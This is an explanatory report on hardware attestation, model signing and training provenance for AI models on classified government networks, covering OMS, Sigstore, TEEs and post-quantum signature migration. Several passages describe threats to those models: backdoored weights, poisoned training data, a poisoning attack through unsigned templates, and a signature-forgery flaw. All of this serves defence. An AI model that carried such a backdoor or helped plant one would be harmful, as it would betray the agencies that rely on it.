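# Hardware Attestation and Cryptographic Provenance for AI Models in Government and Classified Use

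## What must a government trust when it runs an AI model?

In hardware attestation, a computer sends a checker a signed report of its hardware and the software it has loaded. Cryptographic provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was made, with digital signatures that expose later changes. Security engineers developed both for ordinary servers, phones and software. Governments now have a use for them in AI because they run models for intelligence and military work on chips, firmware and code that outsiders made, and no agency can inspect all of it.

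A single deployment can involve several outside companies, as Venado, a supercomputer in New Mexico, shows. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) moved Venado to a classified network and announced in August 2025 that it was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper chips. OpenAI had already named Microsoft as its partner in the work in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, and said that scientists from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the system. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*).

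### Classified networks and commercial suppliers

The United States classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do. Top Secret means that officials expect "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret means "serious damage", and Confidential covers lesser damage. The quoted wording is from *EO 13292*, a presidential order since replaced by one that kept the same levels. Separate networks carry the different levels. The DoD's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists NIPRNet for sensitive unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for Secret and a further service for Top Secret. Cloud services have a parallel scale of Impact Levels. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, sits at Level 5, for sensitive but unclassified work, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals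 with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 6 as going up to Secret and Level 7 as being for highly restricted data. A Level 6 cloud must be a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Classified networks are commonly air-gapped in this way, meaning that they have no link to the internet and staff bring in software and models by controlled transfer.

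Governments run outside products on classified networks mostly because commercial firms have the best ones. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customise one or build their own. The memorandum also orders faster purchasing, to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to intelligence and military staff. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon's procurement strategy is also "commercial-first". The practical rules are still unsettled. On 27 October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a study of the facilities, security approvals and purchasing rules that commercial AI on classified networks would need, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial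 AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

Building a model in-house would only partly remove the need to trust outsiders. An agency that trained its own model from scratch would almost certainly still train and run it on commercial GPUs, with commercial firmware, under an operating system written by thousands of outside developers.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an analyst on a Secret network pastes forty field reports into a chat window and asks where they contradict each other. (The example is a composite and describes no particular agency's system.)

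The text goes first to an application, which checks the analyst's login, adds standing instructions and perhaps fetches related documents. A contractor probably wrote the application. The contractor's developers, the maintainers of any library it uses, or a local administrator could have changed it. The application is the easiest layer to inspect, since the contract can give the agency a right to the source code.

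The application passes the text to the serving software, the program that loads the model, queues requests from many users and divides the GPU's memory among them. vLLM is a widely used open-source example. Companies and volunteers write it, and a smaller group of maintainers decides which changes to accept. Anyone can read the code, but vLLM and its dependencies run to 3.6 million lines, according to *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a paper on keeping users' data apart even when an attacker controls the serving software. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about nine working years to read it all, and new releases would come out in the meantime. The serving software normally handles every user's text unencrypted, so an intruder there could read the forty reports and every other user's text.

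The government must also trust the model weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is a 140-gigabyte file. The developer's staff could have altered it, and so could anyone who slipped material into the training data, ran the download site or administers the agency's storage. An agency can read every number in the file and still learn very little about what the model will do, because nobody wrote the numbers by hand and they do not read like program code. Agencies therefore test the model's behaviour instead. Models bound for GenAI.mil go through security testing that involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency, according to a former official cited by Military Times.

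The serving software runs the arithmetic on the GPU through a driver, which comes from the chipmaker and has high privileges inside the operating system. NVIDIA publishes the source code for part of its driver but ships much of the rest as compiled code, which a buyer can study only by slow reverse engineering.

The operating system, usually Linux, sits under the driver. In a cloud there is also a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. *Here is a GIFT* estimates the host Linux system and the surrounding cloud infrastructure at more than 30 million lines of code. Linux's source code is public, while the cloud provider's own tools generally are not. The hypervisor is especially important on a classified cloud because two agencies' secrets may be on the same hardware with only software separating them. Microsoft notes that virtual separation is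 enough between federal tenants at Level 6.

Firmware ran before any of this, when the server powered on. The motherboard, GPU, network card and management controller each have their own. The management controller is a small separate computer on the board that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the server remotely. Device makers and their subcontractors write the firmware and mostly deliver it compiled. Someone with administrator rights, or an hour alone with the server in a warehouse, might replace it. Antivirus software on the operating system may never detect the change, because the firmware starts first and can control the information the operating system receives.

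The GPU and CPU are the lowest layer a government must trust. One company designs the chip, often with circuit blocks licensed from others, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan makes it, and another firm may package it. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. A laboratory can grind down a sample and photograph it layer by layer, but this destroys the sample and can't establish with certainty what is in any other chip.

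Code or circuitry at a lower layer can alter whatever runs above it, so even a flawless application cannot be trusted if it runs on corrupt firmware. The technical checks therefore begin at the chip and work upwards.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) offers a broader map, drawn up by researchers at Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). Its layers are hardware, compute infrastructure, an "AI core" (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and integration with user interfaces. The map includes training data and the contractors who label it. The analyst's request never reaches either, but both shaped the weights of the model that answers it. The paper also identifies "grey zones", where it is unclear who controls a component or is responsible for it. Pre-trained models are one, since the buyer inherits their behaviour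 without knowing its origins. Another is the tooling that builds and updates software, which commonly pulls packages from public registries, sometimes without anyone deciding to.

In a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations before the researchers' workshop, 78% (probably 14 people) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% (probably five) reported changing vendors over trust or compliance problems. The sample is far too small to estimate anything about governments in general. The results are still a little informative, because the invited organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and the British government, which should be better placed than most to know what they run.

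### Four different fears

An official may distrust this stack for any of four reasons, and a remedy that works for one may do nothing for the others.

One risk is that somebody alters a file, a firmware image or a server between its maker and the agency. Plexal and GCSCC describe a case from December 2022, when attackers put a package called torchtriton on the main public index of Python software. It imitated a genuine component of PyTorch, a framework that much AI software depends on, and stole data from the machines of people who installed it. Cryptography protects against tampering fairly well, at least for files. If the maker signs the file and the buyer checks the signature, a substitute fails the check.

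Theft is a separate risk, because a thief can copy a model's file without changing it. Developers worry about their weights being stolen; Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto public sites in 2023. Agencies worry about their queries and documents, and also about their weights if they have trained a model further on classified reports, since a model can reproduce pieces of its training data. Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security company Fortanix, argued in a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network that an air gap stops attacks over the internet but does not stop an administrator, or someone with an administrator's stolen password, from reading a running model's memory from the console. His company has an interest in the remedy, but his point about the console is hard to dispute. The remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a running program.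 RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an encryption engine that encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when the processor needs it. The administrator then sees ciphertext, but the agency must trust the chipmaker instead of the administrator.

A hidden flaw may also have been there from the start. A deliberate flaw that waits for a trigger is called a backdoor, and it can be in a chip, a program or a set of weights. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders put malicious code into the company's own software update, and thousands of customers installed it as a normal update. Comparing what they received with what the vendor sent would have shown no difference. Guidance from eight countries, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's NCSC and its partners issued in 2026,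 acknowledges that hashes and signatures cover nothing that happened before publication. For flaws introduced earlier, a government has to rely on testing, vetting the supplier and demanding records of how the product was made. These all give weaker assurance than a signature check gives against tampering.

Finally, the supplier may openly change or withhold the product. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a fielded AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's research chief calling its reliance on a single model a mistake. Hosting the model on government premises solves only part of the problem. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on distributed AI computing, points out that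 a locally hosted model may still need a foreign login service, a download, a decryption key held by someone else or an outside control service before it will run. It recommends listing all such dependencies. The remedies are mainly contracts, second suppliers and tests with the outside connection cut.

These remedies can work against each other. A GPU that accepts only firmware signed by its maker stops an intruder from installing a malicious version, but it also stops the government from installing a repaired one if the maker declines to fix a fault. A developer can protect weights from theft by encrypting them so that only an approved TEE can decrypt them, but this may also prevent the buyer from examining them.

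### The basic tools

Nearly every check on the stack starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 hexadecimal digits whatever the file's size. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. In practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash, so an agency that knows the right hash for its 140-gigabyte model can detect a change to a single weight.

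The agency also needs a way to confirm that it has the right hash, because an attacker who swaps the file on a website can also swap the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this. The developer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody replaces a model on a disk while a courier is taking it to a classified site, the check fails on arrival because that person does not have the developer's private key and cannot sign the replacement.

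An agency with ten thousand GPUs cannot collect each one's public key by hand, so it relies on a certificate chain, in which a signature made with one key authenticates the next. The manufacturer uses its master key to sign a key for a product line, then uses that key to sign the key inside each GPU. The agency then needs to obtain only the master public key by a safe route.

Every chain of checks ends at a root of trust, a component that nothing else in the chain checks. It is usually hardware. A typical example is a small start-up program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip. This program runs first and verifies the firmware's signature before handing over control. An update may be unable to repair a flaw in it.

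Verified boot means that a machine refuses to run code without a valid signature. The machine can also measure code, which means hashing each piece as it loads and recording the hash in protected storage. Suppose a technician installs last year's firmware, which has a known security hole. Verified boot may let it run because the maker's signature is genuine, but anyone who reads the record can tell from the hash that the firmware is last year's.

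Hardware attestation is how somebody elsewhere gets to read it. Suppose a key server holds the key that decrypts the model weights. Before releasing the key, it sends the GPU server a fresh random number, and the GPU server returns its measurements and that number under a signature from a key in its hardware. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old report. The key server, acting as the verifier, compares the measurements with its reference values, the list of known good ones, and releases the key if they match. (RAND uses "attestation" more widely, to include assurances about a model's performance or fairness. A hardware report contains nothing about either.)

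Provenance covers what happened to a model before delivery. A developer might sign a statement that the weights with a certain hash came from a certain training program and dataset. If researchers later find poisoned pages in that dataset, the agency can look up which of its models were trained on it. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, serves the same purpose for software libraries. With either record, the agency must trust that the signer was honest and careful.

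The table returns to the analyst's request and sets each layer beside the techniques meant to check it.

| Layer | Technique meant to check it | Question the technique answers |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Signed release; bill of materials | Is this the version the agency approved, and which libraries are in it? |
| Serving software | Signed packages; build provenance; bill of materials | Did the project's maintainers release this code, and from which source? |
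| Model weights | Signed model file; training provenance | Is this the developer's file, and how does the developer say it came about? |
| Drivers | Signature check; measurement at loading | Did the chipmaker issue this driver, and which version did the machine load? |
| Operating system and hypervisor | Verified boot; measurement; attestation, with a TEE to shut out the operator | What did this server start, and can its administrator read the analyst's reports? |
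| Firmware | Verified boot from a root of trust; measurement; attestation | Did the device maker sign this firmware, and is it the current version? |
| GPU and CPU | Certificate chain to the manufacturer; vetted supply chain; physical inspection of samples | Did the named company make this chip, and who has handled it since? |

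## What does a signature on a model prove?

A model usually consists of several files. These include the weights, a configuration file with the network's dimensions, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers, and often a template that wraps the user's words before the model receives them. Changing any of these can change what the model does, so the developer has to sign the whole set together. The main open format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), who work for Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version of the software on 4 April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

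### From a folder of files to a signature

The signing program first hashes every file in the model's folder. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, which it puts into a standard form so that the same entries always give the same bytes. It then signs the manifest with the developer's private key. The output is a small, separate file distributed alongside the model. The method works for any file type because it doesn't change the model itself (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature file nests three older software-signing formats: an in-toto statement holds the manifest, a DSSE envelope joins it to its signature, and a Sigstore bundle adds the public key or certificates that the recipient needs.

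The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the results with the hashes listed there. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, counts the signature as valid only if every component matches. Hashing takes most of the time, though a program can hash several files, or several parts of one large file, at once.

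Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the problems with two simpler designs. If the developer signed each file separately, somebody could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration and every signature would still be valid. If the developer signed one large archive, a user who needed a single file would have to download and hash the whole archive.

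Suppose a developer signs a model with three files. The manifest, with invented hashes cut to four digits, lists `config.json` as 7c1e, `tokenizer.json` as b90a and `weights.safetensors` as 3f52. Three things might happen on the way to the agency:

| Change | What the recipient's program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of the weights changes | `weights.safetensors` now hashes to e8d4, and the manifest says 3f52 | Fails |
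| Somebody adds `loader.py` | All three listed files match, but the folder holds a file that is not on the list | Fails only if the program also looks for unlisted files |
| `tokenizer.json` becomes `tokenizer_old.json` | A listed file is missing, and an unlisted file has the hash b90a | Fails |

An attacker who changed the byte could also correct the manifest to e8d4, but the signature on the manifest would then fail. An added file leaves the signed files intact, but some serving software runs code that it finds in a model's folder, so the check has to confirm that every file in the folder is in the manifest, as well as the reverse. CoSAI suggests that sites hosting models could refuse uploads that contain anything the manifest does not cover. Renaming a file doesn't change its contents, but software finds files by name. If someone swapped the names of two files, a bare list of hashes would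 look the same, but pairing each path with its hash exposes the swap. Red Hat engineers tested a deletion by signing a small IBM model and removing `config.json`, and got a "signature mismatch" error.

A signature protects only what the developer chose to sign. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and metadata around a model. It succeeds when the developer has signed only the weights, which the paper calls common practice. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but public model sites rarely do this because people treat templates as code to edit freely.

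A signature made at publication doesn't show whether an insider changed the weights in the weeks after training ended. Similarly, if an agency checks a model on arrival but loads it a month later, the check won't detect changes made in between. CoSAI therefore advises signing the files as soon as they exist and checking them again just before the program loads them into memory.

### Whose signature is it?

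A hash alone cannot show whether a model's bytes "were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). A signature helps only by linking those bytes to someone. The strength of that link depends on the kind of key used, and OMS allows several kinds.

With a bare key pair, the developer generates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public one. The public key contains no information about who owns it, so the agency must obtain it by a safe route, record whose it is and protect that record from tampering. This is manageable for one agency with one supplier. A self-signed certificate adds a name to the key, but it is no better as evidence of who owns the key because the signer wrote the name.

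An organisation can instead issue certificates to its own staff and build systems, using the same kind of certificate chain that a chipmaker uses for its GPUs. The recipient then trusts everyone who can issue a certificate under the organisation's root certificate, and their procedures for deciding who gets one. Defence ministries already run certificate authorities for logins and email, so this option probably suits them best.

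Sigstore, a free signing service that began with open-source software, removes the need for long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub, or an automated training job uses its own identity. The signer's computer makes a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that binds the public key to that identity for about ten minutes. The computer signs the manifest and discards the private key. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, an append-only public record. The log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so a recipient can still accept the signature years later. To check the signature, the recipient must specify the identity it expects and the company that verified the login.

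Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for every training pipeline. The recipient has to trust the login provider, the certificate authority and the log's operators. For classified work, the public log would also reveal who signed a file and the file's hash. OMS also supports private Sigstore installations, which an agency could run on an air-gapped network.

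### Stolen keys and deceived signers

A thief who copies a private key that has no certificate can sign any number of models without alerting the owner, and the signatures will pass verification until each recipient deletes the matching public key. If the key has a certificate, the organisation that issued it can revoke it, but a computer that has not received the revocation will still accept the thief's signatures. The organisation must also work out which past signatures came from the thief, which is hard without trustworthy dates. Keeping the key inside a hardware device that signs on request prevents copying, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later release of the OMS software, supports such devices. However, an intruder who gains access to the device can still use it to sign models.

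With Sigstore, the thief has to steal a login, and every false signature appears in the log under the victim's name. A company that monitors the log can therefore discover that somebody has released a model under its name. The log does not block the release, and it helps only if someone reads it.

A flaw in Sigstore temporarily removed much of this advantage. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, shows how one stolen login token could have produced valid signatures indefinitely. The flaw involved Ed25519, a signature method in which the public key is a point on a curve and the check multiplies that point by a hash of the message. Sigstore allowed the public key to be the one point that behaves like zero. Multiplying that point by any hash gives the same result, so a single 64-byte signature was valid for every message. The ten-minute limit did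 not prevent this, because Sigstore's timestamps cover the signature. Since the signature never changed, a timestamp from the first ten minutes worked for every later forgery. Chainguard reported the problem on 22 November, and the maintainers issued fixes the same day. Recipients also had to install the fixes, because the programs that check signatures were flawed too.

An attacker who can fool the signer doesn't need to steal the signing key. SolarWinds signed the malicious update itself, although CoSAI cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys. Ordinary software libraries have a similar weakness. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), Nesbitt points out that a registry's signature shows only that a package matches what somebody uploaded. The registry signs a release that an attacker uploads with a stolen token just as it signs a genuine one.

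A signature is best read as a statement by a named party, as CoSAI recommends. CoSAI separates three things a party might sign: that a model has a certain hash, that it came from a certain process and inputs, or that it has some property, such as a score on a test. The cryptography shows who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since. If the statement is false, the recipient can do little except trust that party less in future. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

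CoSAI's further claim that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is true only for recipients who learned the developer's identity from somewhere other than the distributor. A recipient who copies the expected identity from the download page gains no protection, since whoever replaced the model could also replace the identity. An impostor can also open an account with a name similar to a well-known laboratory's and put a valid signature on a bad model. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that a participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 called it an open problem to confirm that a downloaded model came from its claimed author. OMS has since supplied the mechanism, but users still need a reliable list of which identities sign for which developers.

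### Do open models have a supply-chain problem?

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) make the academic case for signing models in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that people who download open models face significant supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker may replace a model with malware. A developer may have trained the model with a vulnerable version of a software framework, on poisoned data, or on data it had no right to use. *Position* proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of the datasets behind them.

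A signature lets a recipient who checks it detect that a model has been replaced. It does not protect against poisoned data or vulnerable frameworks, which do their harm before anyone signs. Proofs about datasets could narrow that gap, but they depend on good training records, and a dataset can match the publisher's description exactly and still contain poisoned data that nobody has noticed.

Maruseac, one of the paper's six authors, leads the OMS project, so the paper is partly a case for its authors' own tool. But the problem it describes is real. Hugging Face, the largest public site for models, hosts more than two million, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories give little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Anyone can falsify the documentation, and a model whose page says its developer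 trained it from scratch may be a modified copy of another.

A developer's signature on the original weights does not cover the quantized copies that many people run instead. In these copies, somebody, usually a third party, has rounded each weight to about four bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantized format, GGUF, and found 198 with usable files. None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file, because none recorded the compiler and settings used to build the conversion program.

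Those settings matter because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. The difference can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and so the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed their inputs except for the compiler setting and, for some models, the list of how to treat each layer. After supplying the missing information, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary x86 processors. So the problem seems to be mostly incomplete records, which could be fixed.

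The person who converted the model could sign the copy, but the signature would prove only who made it, and a copy with a backdoor can carry a valid signature too. An agency can instead check the developer's signature on the original weights, do the conversion itself and sign the result with its own key. Liu and Tsai's sample consists largely of files for people who run models on their own computers, so the figure of zero is weaker evidence about data centres that get their files straight from the developer.

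### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. It has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, whose editors include an NVIDIA employee. Google was prototyping the format in 2025, according to HiddenLayer, which helped to write it. The OMS developers designed their software so that two large sites, Hugging Face and Kaggle, could check signatures at upload and show the result on a model's page. However, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that signing of complete model bundles was still rare on open sites in August 2026.

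Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a July study of how servers fetch models, reports real adoption by producers but finds that enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual", so somebody has to remember to run the check or write it into a script. Red Hat sells a tool that automates the check on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. It adds a verification step to each job that carries a certain label, and the model loads only if the step succeeds. Jobs without the label presumably go unchecked, so an agency would also want a rule that rejects them.

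A government buyer, unlike a member of the public, can require by contract that the supplier sign the complete bundle, name the certificate it will use, and hand over the root certificate in person.

### How long will the signatures hold?

All of this depends on nobody being able to work out a private key from its public key. A large quantum computer could do so for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most widely used families. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, reports that Sigstore can sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. No quantum computer can yet break these methods at the key sizes in use, but the US government has decided to act before one can.

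The National Security Agency (NSA) sets cryptographic rules for "national security systems", which include most systems of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Its current list of approved methods is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), a set of NSA slides, lists ML-DSA-87 as the general signature method, LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware, and SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing. New purchases must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. All equipment should support quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030, and all systems should be using it by 2031.

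A model signed in the manner of the 2025 OMS documents would not comply, because they name SHA-256 and BLAKE2 for hashing and neither is on the NSA's general list. Replacing the signature method matters more than replacing the hash. Quantum computers weaken RSA much more than they weaken hashes, and the version of LMS that the NSA recommends is itself built on a shortened SHA-256. OMS is well placed to change its signature method. The NSA wants plain ML-DSA-87, not the variant that first hashes the message, and this is practical because the message is a manifest of a few kilobytes, not 140 gigabytes of weights. Since the signature is a separate file, an agency can also re-sign an old model without altering it. It should do so while the old signature is still good evidence, because afterwards it would have no proof of what it was re-signing.

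Firmware is the more urgent case, because a chip's root of trust is often permanent. The NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that the algorithms in it "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" (quoted in The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). A GPU server that an agency buys today with an elliptic-curve root could still be running in 2031 with no way to upgrade the root. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA advises prioritizing quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, and planning to replace hardware where necessary.

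LMS and XMSS suit firmware because their security depends only on a hash function, which cryptographers understand well. Each signing key is a large stock of one-time keys, and using one of these twice may allow forgeries, so the signer must track which ones it has used. A chipmaker that issues a few releases a year can do this, but it would be harder in a training pipeline that signs new files all day. ML-DSA-87 does not have this restriction.

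A partial move to quantum-resistant methods protects signatures less than it protects encryption. Stern calculates that upgrading 99% of devices secures about 98% of the communications between pairs of them. But to forge a signature, an attacker needs only one old identity that the recipient still accepts. A server that accepts both ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA is therefore no more secure than one that accepts only ECDSA, and the agency benefits only when it withdraws the old certificates. The Pentagon's certificate authority plans to set up a quantum-resistant root in 2027.

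AI systems have begun to test these algorithms. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number, with Claude adapting open-source software to run on GPUs. The work took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, or about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*. The underlying algorithm did not become appreciably faster. By a rough calculation from its standard running-time formula, factoring a 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years, which a fleet of 10,000 GPUs could finish in about a month. By the same formula, a 2048-bit key is tens of billions of times harder to factor than the 896-bit one. Any supplier that still signs models with a 1024-bit key should replace it now. An old device whose boot code accepts only such a key is a worse problem, because a well-funded state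 could forge firmware for it and the owner may be unable to change the key.

Rumours in late November that an AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA have so far come to nothing, according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that Google's factoring results of 25 November do not break RSA either.

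In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. HAWK is no longer a candidate for a US standard. The attack shows that a scheme can withstand years of expert review and then be seriously weakened within weeks. It has no direct effect on model or firmware signing because nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic said the attack did not affect other US standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

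Anthropic published a result on 30 November that matters for model signing because it concerns the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Claude found a quantum algorithm that would beat earlier attacks on versions of the problem much larger than those in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, finds that at the sizes in use the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, which are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest version of ML-DSA, and ML-DSA-87 is the largest. The group expects the attack to improve, and it advises organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level they can, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

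Combining signature schemes would be easy for models. A developer could sign the same manifest with both ML-DSA-87 and a hash-based method, which the lattice result does not affect, and the agency could require both signatures to verify. The second signature would add only kilobytes to a model of many gigabytes. For a chip's root of trust, however, the manufacturer would have to build in both verification routines before the chip left the factory.

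## Can a buyer check how a model was made?

An agency can use a valid signature to check who released a model, but not what the developer started from or what data it used. Suppose a domestic contractor offers an agency an eight-billion-weight model for summarising field reports. The contractor made it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing "base" model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The contractor has signed the files properly and says the base is its own work. The agency wants to know whether the base is a renamed foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

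Similarly, in March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). eWeek credits users with spotting references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees.

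The agency could ask for the contractor's declaration, a record made by attested machines during training, or evidence it can check by calculation. Each option relies less on the contractor's honesty than the one before it.

### The declared record

Two common formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Software engineers use signed build statements to record how a product was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a format for these statements and guidance on protecting the build in stages. A related framework, in-toto, connects the statements from separate steps. A buyer can use in-toto to check that the expected parties carried out the expected steps in the right order (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, *Atlas*, 2025).

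*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes putting the facts about training into in-toto statements and the facts about the release into a CycloneDX bill of materials. The table shows a shortened record of this kind for the contractor's model, with invented entries and hashes cut to four digits.

| Field | Entry | Can the agency test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | FieldSum-8B, hash a41c | Yes, by hashing the delivered file |
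| File format | Safetensors, no custom code | Yes, by inspecting the files |
| Malware scan | No findings | Yes, by running a scanner again |
| Test scores | 81% on a public summarising test | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Base model | Harbor-Base-8B, hash 77e0 | Partly: it can hash the base if the contractor supplies it, but the hash does not show where the base came from |
| Fine-tuning data | reports-v3, hash 5d12 | Partly: it can hash the data, but cannot tell whether training used it |
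| Training code | Version 9f3b | Partly: it can read the code, but cannot tell whether it ran |
| Settings and random seed | Hash c6e8 | Only by repeating the training |
| Hardware and dates | 64 GPUs, 3–9 June | No |

The agency can test the fields about the delivered file fairly well, but it can test the fields about the file's history only poorly. A buyer with the source code for ordinary software can sometimes rebuild the program and compare it with the vendor's copy, but few buyers can afford to repeat the training of a large model.

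Tan and colleagues would put an automatic gate in front of an agency's systems, which admits, quarantines or blocks each model according to its record. The gate would catch a missing signature or an unsafe file format. It would probably admit a model with a complete, properly signed and false record. (The proposal has no test results yet.)

The agency can also run a simple check itself. Many developers fine-tune with a method called LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small additional file, the adapter. If the contractor used LoRA, the agency can ask for the base and the adapter separately and compare the base's hash with those of published models. This would catch a supplier who had only renamed the file, but changing a single weight would defeat the check. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*,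 add that the record must bind the adapter to the base.

### Records that machines make during training

Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas so that a program running inside a TEE, and not the contractor's staff, writes the record. For the contractor's model, it would work as follows:

1. The contractor hashes the base model's training data (2b90) and enters the hash in a transparency log before training starts.
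2. The training job starts inside the TEE. The Atlas program measures the software, hashes the data it receives and compares that hash with the log. When training ends, it hashes the checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights (77e0). It then signs a record of the inputs, software, settings and output, using a key that the TEE generated.
3. A fine-tuning job loads checkpoint 77e0 and the field reports (5d12). The program verifies the checkpoint's record and includes that record's hash in a new one, together with the hash of the finished model (a41c).
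4. The agency starts from a41c. It checks the signatures and file hashes, then the attestation reports from the TEEs, and follows the included hashes back to the original data.

Because the contractor committed to the hash 2b90 in advance, it cannot present a cleaner dataset as the one it used. The agency or an auditor would still have to examine the dataset, because its contents can't be read from the hash.

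If the contractor had fine-tuned a foreign model, that model's hash would appear as an input in step 3. The contractor could change one weight first so that the hash matched no public model. But the chain would then end at a file with no history, which should make the agency suspicious. The agency should therefore require a chain that goes back to random starting weights.

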